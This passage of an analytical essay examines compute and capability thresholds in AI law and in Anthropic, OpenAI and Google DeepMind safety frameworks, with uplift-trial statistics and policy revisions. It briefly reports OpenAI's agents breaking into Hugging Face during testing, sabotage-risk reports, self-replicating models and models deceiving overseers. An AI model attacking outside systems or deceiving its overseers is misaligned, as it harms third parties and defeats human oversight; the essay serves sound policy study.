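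A compute threshold does not cover risky models trained with less compute. In the EU, the Commission can partly remedy this by designating individual models below the threshold, but it first has to learn of the model and gather evidence, and by then people may already be using it. If the developer has released the parameters for anyone to download, the safeguards are easier to remove and harder to restore. The California law includes no comparable power to cover an individual model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

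Al Ramiah and colleagues go well beyond using compute thresholds as a filter. They propose an international system that would stop any training run above a set amount of compute, partly through controls built into the chips. They argue that tests of dangerous abilities cannot find kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, whereas a cap on compute works before such abilities emerge. That is a reasonable argument for acting before training starts. But a ban makes every false alarm far more serious, since there is no later test to clear a harmless model. Developers who found more efficient methods could also still reach the same abilities below the cap.

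### Other things a law could measure

| Measure | When a developer knows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Ignores efficiency, test-time compute and how people use the model |
| Cost of training | Before training, roughly | Hard to compare between developers |
| Developer's revenue or staff | At any time | Small firms can build powerful models |
| Results of evaluations | After training | Little agreement on which tests to trust |
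| Number of users | After release | Comes late, and developers of downloadable models may not know it |

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to choose a measure that matches their aim. Legislators worried about misuse should look at how models perform on tests of the relevant skills. AI companies also base their own capability thresholds on such tests. Legislators worried about widespread dependence on a model should count its users. The EU does this for online platforms, which face stricter rules once they reach 45 million monthly users.

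Another option is an index that combines many tests of general ability. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems whose performance on a broad set of such tests is no more than a year behind the best. This definition measures ability directly, and its standard rises as the best systems improve. However, it covers many systems when progress is fast and very few when progress is slow, because last year's best score is then close to this year's. A general index can also miss a model that is poor at most things but dangerous in one field, such as one trained on biological data. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for such risks, and they acknowledge that imperfect proxies like compute are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

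### Changing the figures

Of these laws, the AI Act has the quickest amendment procedure. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and to add other tests of ability. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not need the full process for passing a law.

The Commission had not changed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of its consolidated text of the Act. The Act's first substantive amendment came into force that day. It postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As training becomes more efficient, more capable models can fall below an unchanged threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability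 falls threefold each year, by August 2026 a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model from August 2024, when the Act came into force, with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad tests of ability to set each new threshold. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than its predecessors needed, regulators would lower the threshold, leaving a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. If a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations matched the scores of the original 10^25 models, the new threshold would be somewhere below 3 × 10^24. Regulators would still have to agree on the tests, but an error in a test would shift the threshold for everyone instead of deciding whether a single model is regulated.

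California's law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, including the 10^26 and $500 million figures. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can act on them.

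## AI capability thresholds and the "cannot rule out" test

Legislators use training compute mainly to decide which developers to watch. Developers' own safety policies depend more on capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards. Capability thresholds have become the most common type in these policies, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit body of major AI developers. The forum leaves open how a developer should decide that a model has crossed a threshold. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have often used a rule-out test, under which the safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model has not reached the threshold.

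### From a feared attack to a safeguard

A developer cannot stage a biological attack to test whether its model would help, so it starts by deciding which abilities in a model would make such an attack much more likely. It then chooses tests that would detect signs of those abilities and lists the safeguards a model needs once those signs appear. The table shows these steps for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

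| Link in the chain | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|
| Harm scenario | People with basic technical training acquire and use a weapon capable of catastrophic harm |
| Capability threshold | The model can significantly help them do so |
| Warning from a test | People planning with the model score more than 2.8 times as well as people without it |
| Safeguards | AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3): filters on conversations about such weapons, and over 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model |

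*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers specify a test result level and how strong safeguards must be if a result reaches it. Developers should also use a risk model to explain why safeguards of that strength are enough.

The thresholds are mostly described in words rather than numbers. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. OpenAI tracks three areas, including biology and cybersecurity, and has two levels in each. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability "could introduce unprecedented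 new pathways to severe harm". Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework included one for models that cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack at least tenfold. A developer can apply this numerical threshold only if it knows what such attacks cost without AI.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic explained at the launch that its policy at the time required ASL-3 safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The second condition puts the burden of proof on the developer, as American law does with pesticide makers.

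Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes two kinds of test. A weak result on a *rule-out* test establishes that a model is below a threshold, while a strong result on a *rule-in* test establishes that the model has crossed it. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, and rule-in tests are harder to run because they usually need human participants. A model can easily do too well on a rule-out test to be placed below the threshold, but not well enough on a rule-in test to establish that it has crossed it.

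The most informative test was an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Consultants from Deloitte scored the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
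|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis had put the acceptable ratio at 2.8 or less, and had found that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, so on a literal reading the trial ruled out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule this out and applied the ASL-3 safeguards. It released Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard.

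This caution is reasonable because the groups were small. If the margins in the table are 95% intervals with independent, normally distributed errors, the true ratio for Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 5, with about a 36% chance that it is above 2.8. For Sonnet 4, that chance is between 5 and 7%, depending on the approximation.

A developer can apply the percentile rule for fish catches to these figures. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected is nine times as bad as burdening a harmless one, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. This puts Opus 4 under ASL-3 but not Sonnet 4, which matches Anthropic's decisions. Opus 4 would still need ASL-3 if leaving a dangerous model unprotected were only about 1.8 times as bad as burdening a harmless one.

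The trial could not have shown that a model reached the threshold ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker proxy than a real attempt, in which people need materials, practical skill and persistence. Every participant made at least one critical mistake. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from AI.

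### The other tests of Opus 4

Anthropic's other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would have ruled the threshold out and one above 80% would have ruled it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64%, so neither task ruled the threshold out for it. Anthropic justified Sonnet 4's lower classification by noting that it scored below the rule-in level. A strict rule-out test would have required more evidence, and Anthropic had some, including the uplift trial and a report from Deloitte's experts that Sonnet 4 was clearly less capable than Opus 4.

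A model had to beat experts on 27 of 33 questions about biological weapons to cause alarm. Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable. Outside testers were more worried. Some reported that Opus 4 performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before, and Deloitte's experts found substantially increased risk in parts of the process.

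Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for adopting the safeguards before establishing whether the model needed them. The company wanted them ready before a model definitely needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. It also observed that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer when the model is close to it. Waiting for certainty would have meant delaying the release or selling the model with weaker protection in the meantime.

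Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests cleared it, but in practice the safeguards became permanent for its leading models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the 2026 policy by the research organisation GovAI, the company now commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the threshold for known weapons had been met. By then it had a year of practice with the safeguards because of its early decision on Opus 4.

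### OpenAI from High to Critical

OpenAI applied the same reasoning three times between July 2025 and August 2026. The table also shows the firmer judgement that followed in September.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer | High in biology, as a precaution | Release with extra safeguards against misuse |
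| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Release with extra safeguards against misuse |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased | Cannot rule out Critical in cybersecurity | Tighter controls inside the company |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Full cyber abilities for a small group of testers only |

In 2025 OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it also had no definitive evidence of the cyberattack capability in question, but could not rule it out. Both systems were ready for release, so the safeguards were mainly aimed at users.

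The August decision on Astra concerned the higher threshold and affected work inside the company. OpenAI requires safeguards against Critical capabilities during development as well as after release, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even if no customer has access to it. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

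By 18 August OpenAI had what it called preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this evidence and the July incident in which the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident showed that a model can do real damage while it is being tested. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

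On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI moved from doubt to a positive finding and designated the model Critical. The precautionary judgement had brought in tighter controls 25 days before this finding would have required them. Two days after the designation, OpenAI still began giving selected customers access to a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

None of these judgements came with a probability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI set no required level of assurance and had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Without a required level of assurance, "cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. If a model like Sonnet 4 had a 7% chance of being dangerous, a developer that required 95% confidence in its safety would have applied ASL-3 safeguards, while one that required only 90% would not.

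### Judgements that a model is below a threshold

Anthropic did rule out the next threshold, ASL-4, for Opus 4 in May 2025. That threshold concerned substantial help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Opus 4 performed about as well as its predecessor on computational biology and creative biology tasks, and could not complete them consistently. Expert testers thought it unlikely to help specialists much in developing new threats. Anthropic called its work on this scenario preliminary, but the evidence was consistent, and the model appeared to be well below the threshold.

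Another of the company's thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to establish with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. Anthropic (2025) had tried out such a report on Opus 4 and published a review of it by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

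Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, is higher than its threshold for known kinds. It concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

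These two findings are compatible, because a model can speed up a team's work without replacing the expert the team lacks. But the difference between strong help and replacement is a matter of degree, and testers have to judge it from partial evidence because running the whole process would be unethical. Anthropic had also reworded this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the system card, saying the new wording matched the threat more closely. The company added protections against new kinds of weapons as well, rather than relying on its verdict alone.

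### Intermediate warning levels

A threshold that describes a complete attack makes it easy to conclude that a model is safe. Testers can argue that the model has not crossed the threshold by finding one step where the model fails, but they need evidence about the whole process to show that it has.

The risk may have risen a great deal by then. In the earlier example, an attack has five stages, each with a 20% chance of success. If AI raised the chance to 60% at four stages and made no difference at the fifth, the attack would succeed about once in 39 attempts instead of about once in 3,000. That is an 81-fold increase, yet a developer could still truthfully report that the model gave no help with an essential step. The argument from a missing step is sound only if people almost always fail at that step without help.

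One proposal is to keep the present thresholds and add intermediate warning levels beneath them, each for a single bottleneck. Developers would commit in advance to which results trigger a response, using measures such as how much faster people complete a step with AI or how often an expert has to correct the model. A strong result on one step would then be a reason for more safeguards, and a developer that did not want to add them would have to explain why.

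This would suit the evidence that developers can collect, and it would leave them less room to decide what a result means after seeing it. It would also produce more false alarms, since a model may remove one obstacle and leave the others in place. Publishing the levels could be risky. Anthropic withholds the details of the attacks it worries about most to avoid encouraging anyone to try them, and a public list of bottlenecks would reveal some of the same information. Outside assessors could check the levels confidentially.

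### Safety margins

A model can become more capable after its developer has tested it, for example when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. Developers therefore set warning scores below the level they consider dangerous. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with an *alert threshold*, a score that a model is meant to reach before it reaches the critical capability level. The gap between 2.8 and 5 in Anthropic's uplift trial has a similar purpose.

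The size of the margin should depend on how often the developer tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, measured both the margin and the testing interval in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company was to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and to set the warning score so that a model reaching it would still need a sixfold increase to become dangerous. A model that scored just below the warning score on one test would therefore still be short of the dangerous level at the next.

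Anthropic found the sixfold margin hard to establish. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company reported that the tests in one domain had not been designed to provide the margin and that no technique could predict it with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had omitted basic methods for getting the best performance from a model. It then extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushing testers.

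Whether six months is too long depends on the pace of progress. In an example in Anthropic's 2026 policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace it triples in six months, and a sixfold margin lasts almost ten months. If the rate of progress doubles, which the policy treats as a sign of dramatic acceleration, effective compute grows ninefold in six months and 81-fold in a year, and the same margin lasts about five months. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

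The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 also calls for a safety margin. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and people who get around the safeguards. The Code does not say how large the margin should be, so developers have to choose a figure and defend it to the Commission, whereas a toxicologist can divide by 100.

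### How many numbers the frameworks contain

In a study at the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

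Low scores are partly a result of the criteria, which follow an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers and measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not whether the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the companies could do much better without inventing new practices.

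Anthropic does give some numbers. Under its 2026 policy, AI research counts as automated if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if they probably caused the rate of progress to double. Its figures for the biology tests appear in the system card, next to the results. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

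That flexibility is reasonable because tests quickly become too easy. On a set of virology questions with images, experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic treated that score as its threshold. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten it, so Anthropic declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones. Under a strict rule-out test, exceeding the threshold on a saturated test still removes one piece of evidence that a model is safe. But Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 both beat the experts and were released under ASL-2. A developer that replaces a saturated test with a harder one can raise the effective threshold without changing its written policy.

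### Developers as their own judges

For Opus 4, one team at Anthropic ran the tests and wrote a report, a second team criticised it, and outside experts commented. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then made the decision. The 2026 policy also gives these two the final say in most cases. It requires an outside review only if a risk report covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information, although a trust that helps oversee the company can ask for one at other times. Few other companies have even internal checks. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies zero for the involvement of internal auditors.

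Anthropic and OpenAI classified Opus 4 and Astra, respectively, more strictly than their evidence compelled them to. This is evidence against the suspicion that companies under commercial pressure will always find their models just below the threshold. Anthropic, though, had already built the ASL-3 safeguards, so the stricter classification caused it little disruption. When it ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4, it had not yet defined the safeguards for that level, so a different answer would have been far more disruptive. The evidence for ruling out ASL-4 was good, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust because Anthropic keeps some thresholds and results secret for security reasons. OpenAI's decision on Astra is stronger evidence of good faith because it disrupted the company's own training.

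The law adds little pressure so far. Under California's SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The heavier duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, for which each fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A promise to apply safeguards when a capability "cannot be ruled out" would be hard to enforce unless the developer had stated how sure it needed to be to rule the capability out.

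### The cost of a false alarm

Unnecessary precautions still burden the users of a harmless model. Anthropic's ASL-3 filters are separate AI models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block those related to biological weapons. When Anthropic reran its harmful biology prompts with the filters on, the filters blocked every harmful answer. They also add moderate computing costs and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic calls such errors inevitable but expects them to affect only a narrow range of traffic.

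Even an accurate filter mostly blocks innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are dangerous, and a filter blocks 95 of those along with one in every 1,000 of the rest. It then blocks about 10,000 legitimate conversations, and fewer than 1% of the conversations it blocks are dangerous. Many of the others would come from biologists, doctors and students whose ordinary work resembles what the filter is meant to catch. Anthropic offers exemptions to organisations it has vetted, which helps an established laboratory more than a student or a small company without an existing relationship.

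The conflict is sharper in cybersecurity because defenders look for the same weaknesses as attackers. OpenAI noted that more capable models could strengthen both sides. If only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities, most defenders go without them, which hurts them more if attackers get similar abilities from a rival's model or a stolen one.

A developer should therefore require more evidence before taking a more expensive precaution. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 99 times as bad as putting an unnecessary filter on a harmless one. Under the rule used for Opus 4, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify the filter. If pausing a training run costs 50 times as much as the filter and prevents the same harm, the developer should pause only when the chance of danger is above about one in three. A policy that applies every safeguard as soon as a capability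 "cannot be ruled out" requires the same evidence for both precautions, which gives the developer a reason to rule out the capabilities whose safeguards cost the most.

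## How AI developers have revised their thresholds

AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them without a regulator's consent, so a developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can rewrite the policy that requires it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026.

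Some revision was inevitable. Language models were essentially chat programs when Anthropic wrote the first version of its thresholds, but they can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. Scientists also changed the limit for northern cod, but only after adding almost 30 years of data to the record. Readers can check whether the developer published new evidence about harm with each AI revision.

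### Anthropic's revisions from 2023 to 2025

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI recounts. The October 2024 rewrite kept that pledge but changed how the company would decide whether a model had reached a threshold. Staff had previously run tests specified in advance, but now had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The company had already replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first.

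Anthropic also downgraded one threshold and added another. Under the 2023 version, a model that could replicate itself and adapt without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. Under the 2024 version, such a model would trigger only more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold while it was still learning about the threats, and no longer thought these abilities called for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It cited no experiment for this change. The new threshold covered models that could significantly advance AI development.

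In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, by which time the old promise would have required it to define the tests for ASL-4.

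The change of 14 May 2025 was to a single footnote. ASL-3 requires security against theft of the model, and the footnote lists the thieves Anthropic does not have to be able to stop. The list used to contain only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now covers all insiders working for a state and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons scenario it feared requires many people to have an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. It added that few employees could carry out such a theft.

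That argument is incomplete, because a thief could post the model online, where anyone could use it without filters. Anthropic published no estimate of how likely this was. The company called the change minor, but the change loosened a security standard in the same month the standard first applied to one of its models.

### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026, the policy contained a commitment, in Anthropic's words, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with two lists: measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, and stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

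Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Its tests had become ambiguous. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. A report by the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

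The company could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and instead admitted that it might not be able to keep the pledge. GovAI's analysis also says honesty is better than a commitment a company will not keep, but warns that other developers may use the change to justify weakening their own commitments.

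None of the three reasons is evidence that harm had become less likely. The first, uncertainty about Anthropic's models, is a reason for more caution. The Pacific council's catch rule lowers the catch when uncertainty about a stock is greater, whereas Anthropic cited uncertainty as a reason to drop a firm limit. Critics can also point out that two weeks earlier, the company had said it was becoming harder to establish that Claude Opus 4.6 was below one of its thresholds for automated research.

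Anthropic's main argument in its current policy is that a lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace and leave the careful one unable to do safety research. Suppose five developers each contribute the same amount of risk. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls by a fifth, but if the other four each become 25% riskier, the total doesn't fall at all. If the developer that pauses was only half as risky as each of its rivals, a 12.5% increase is enough to cancel the benefit. The argument is therefore stronger for a developer that is safer than the rest, but any developer can believe that about itself. Anthropic did not estimate how much riskier its rivals would become.

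The revision did add some duties. It introduced Risk Reports, Anthropic's regular reports on the risks of its models, each of which must explain whether the benefits justify the danger. Anthropic must also keep a public list of safety goals. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one merely because it has failed to meet it.

### How to define a doubling of progress

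Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. One way to cross it is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The February 2026 version gave the example of two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, happening in one year. Readers could take that to mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. In April the company specified the first meaning and called the change mostly a clarification.

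The choice between the two meanings makes a large difference. METR, an independent testing organisation, spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company's benchmark scores were improving at only 1.9 times the earlier rate. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and staff may have overestimated it. Even if they did so fivefold, Anthropic would already have passed the threshold under the second meaning.

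In July 2026, version 3.4 settled another case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools brought it back to that rate. AI would then have doubled the pace relative to a world without it, but progress would not have visibly sped up. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might just continue. That is sensible if the worry is runaway acceleration, but it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without reaching the threshold.

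The new wording took effect on 8 July. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic based its case for the July change on the threshold's purpose, and admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

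### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, barred the release of any model rated above "medium" risk. In April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as focusing more sharply on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because the 2023 rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a heavily protected model could have passed under either version. In July 2025 OpenAI treated a system as High in biology for the first time and released it with safeguards.

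The company also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. It said it would address persuasion through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by watching for violations. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the EU's term "systemic risk", has risk tiers for the related danger of harmful manipulation, as well as for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A developer that removes a danger from its own policy may therefore still have to deal with it under the law.

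The second rewrite followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the whole framework. The company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of a strong sense of urgency, and the company said the incident was not the only reason for the rewrite. During the revision, OpenAI extended its monitoring and moved safety checks earlier in development. It had also recently dissolved its Preparedness team, which had run the old framework, and given the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary of press coverage, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI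 Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has mostly widened it since. In February 2025 it recommended a level of security for each critical capability level and added an approach to models that might deceive the people overseeing them. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models. In the February version, however, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it followed the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

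### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic also make some of their duties depend on what others do. The Decoder reported that in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase. Fortune reported that this could extend to models with a critical risk. Anthropic's clauses are in an appendix to its current policy, which uses the term "highly capable" for a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

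| Developer | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own requirements |
| Anthropic | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon | It delays its work until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic | All rivals with highly capable models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | It matches or exceeds their safeguards, with delays if necessary |
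| Anthropic | A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

OpenAI can invoke its clause if even one company is careless, whereas Anthropic has to match its rivals only if all of them are careful. Suppose each developer has four relevant rivals, and each rival independently has an 80% chance of being demonstrably careful. There is a 41% chance that all four are, in which case Anthropic would have to match them. In the other 59% of cases, OpenAI would have grounds to consider an adjustment.

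These clauses require Anthropic to delay only if it also has "strong evidence" about its rivals' safeguards or "clear evidence" that it is ahead. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell, in which case the clauses do not require a delay. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk does little to constrain the company if it counts the rival's release as part of the baseline, because its own release may then appear to add almost no risk. Anthropic limits such reasoning by requiring both its board and the trust that helps oversee the company to approve the Risk Report if it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to an existing risk.

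### Learning, or loosening under pressure

The table compares the main revisions by Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Revision | Effect | How close the models were | Support that the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Mixed | Seven months before the first ASL-3 model | Lessons from a year of testing |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Looser on release | Three months before the first system treated as High | A case for clearer priorities |
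| Anthropic, May 2025 | Looser on security | Same month as the first ASL-3 model | An argument about which thieves matter |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | Opus 4.6 was hard to place below a research threshold | Ambiguous test results and the limits of acting alone |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Narrower research threshold | METR thinks the models may have crossed it | Reasoning about the threshold's purpose |
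| OpenAI, from August 2026 | Stricter in practice, with the new text to follow | Astra might have been Critical | A real break-in and early tests of Astra |

Critics of the companies can point to the third column. Loose wording places no burden on developers while models are weak, and they repeatedly changed the wording when a model was about to make it burdensome. The developers can reply that they also learn at that point whether a rule works. Nobody had tried to apply ASL-3 before 2025, and a company that never revised its early guesses would be enforcing some that it knew to be wrong. The 2023 threshold for self-replication may have been one of them, since a model that can copy itself is not necessarily able to do much damage.

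The last column is more useful than timing for settling the dispute, because both accounts predict revisions close to the threshold. Only the August 2026 rewrite came with new evidence about harm, and that evidence supported stricter rules. The revisions that loosened rules relied on arguments about definitions, priorities, likely attackers or competitors. Some of those arguments are good, but outsiders have no data to check them against, and the company making them saves money or time if they are accepted.

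The companies' strict classification of Opus 4 and Astra counts in their favour, but it does not show whether a company would keep its rules if they threatened its position.

### Who can check a revision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes, which is why outsiders can trace the footnote of May 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on threshold changes since the previous report, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original text of safety goals that the company has met or changed. One goal was to build an internal method of defeating the company's own biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as hundreds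 of paid outsiders. The archive lists a target date of January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026.

A change log shows revisions but does not prevent them. Anthropic must consult the trust about changes to the policy, but the trust has no stated veto over them. Since April 2026, the trust has had to approve the choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The July 2026 revision both strengthened and weakened internal scrutiny. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, but it has to show the full text to only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read it.

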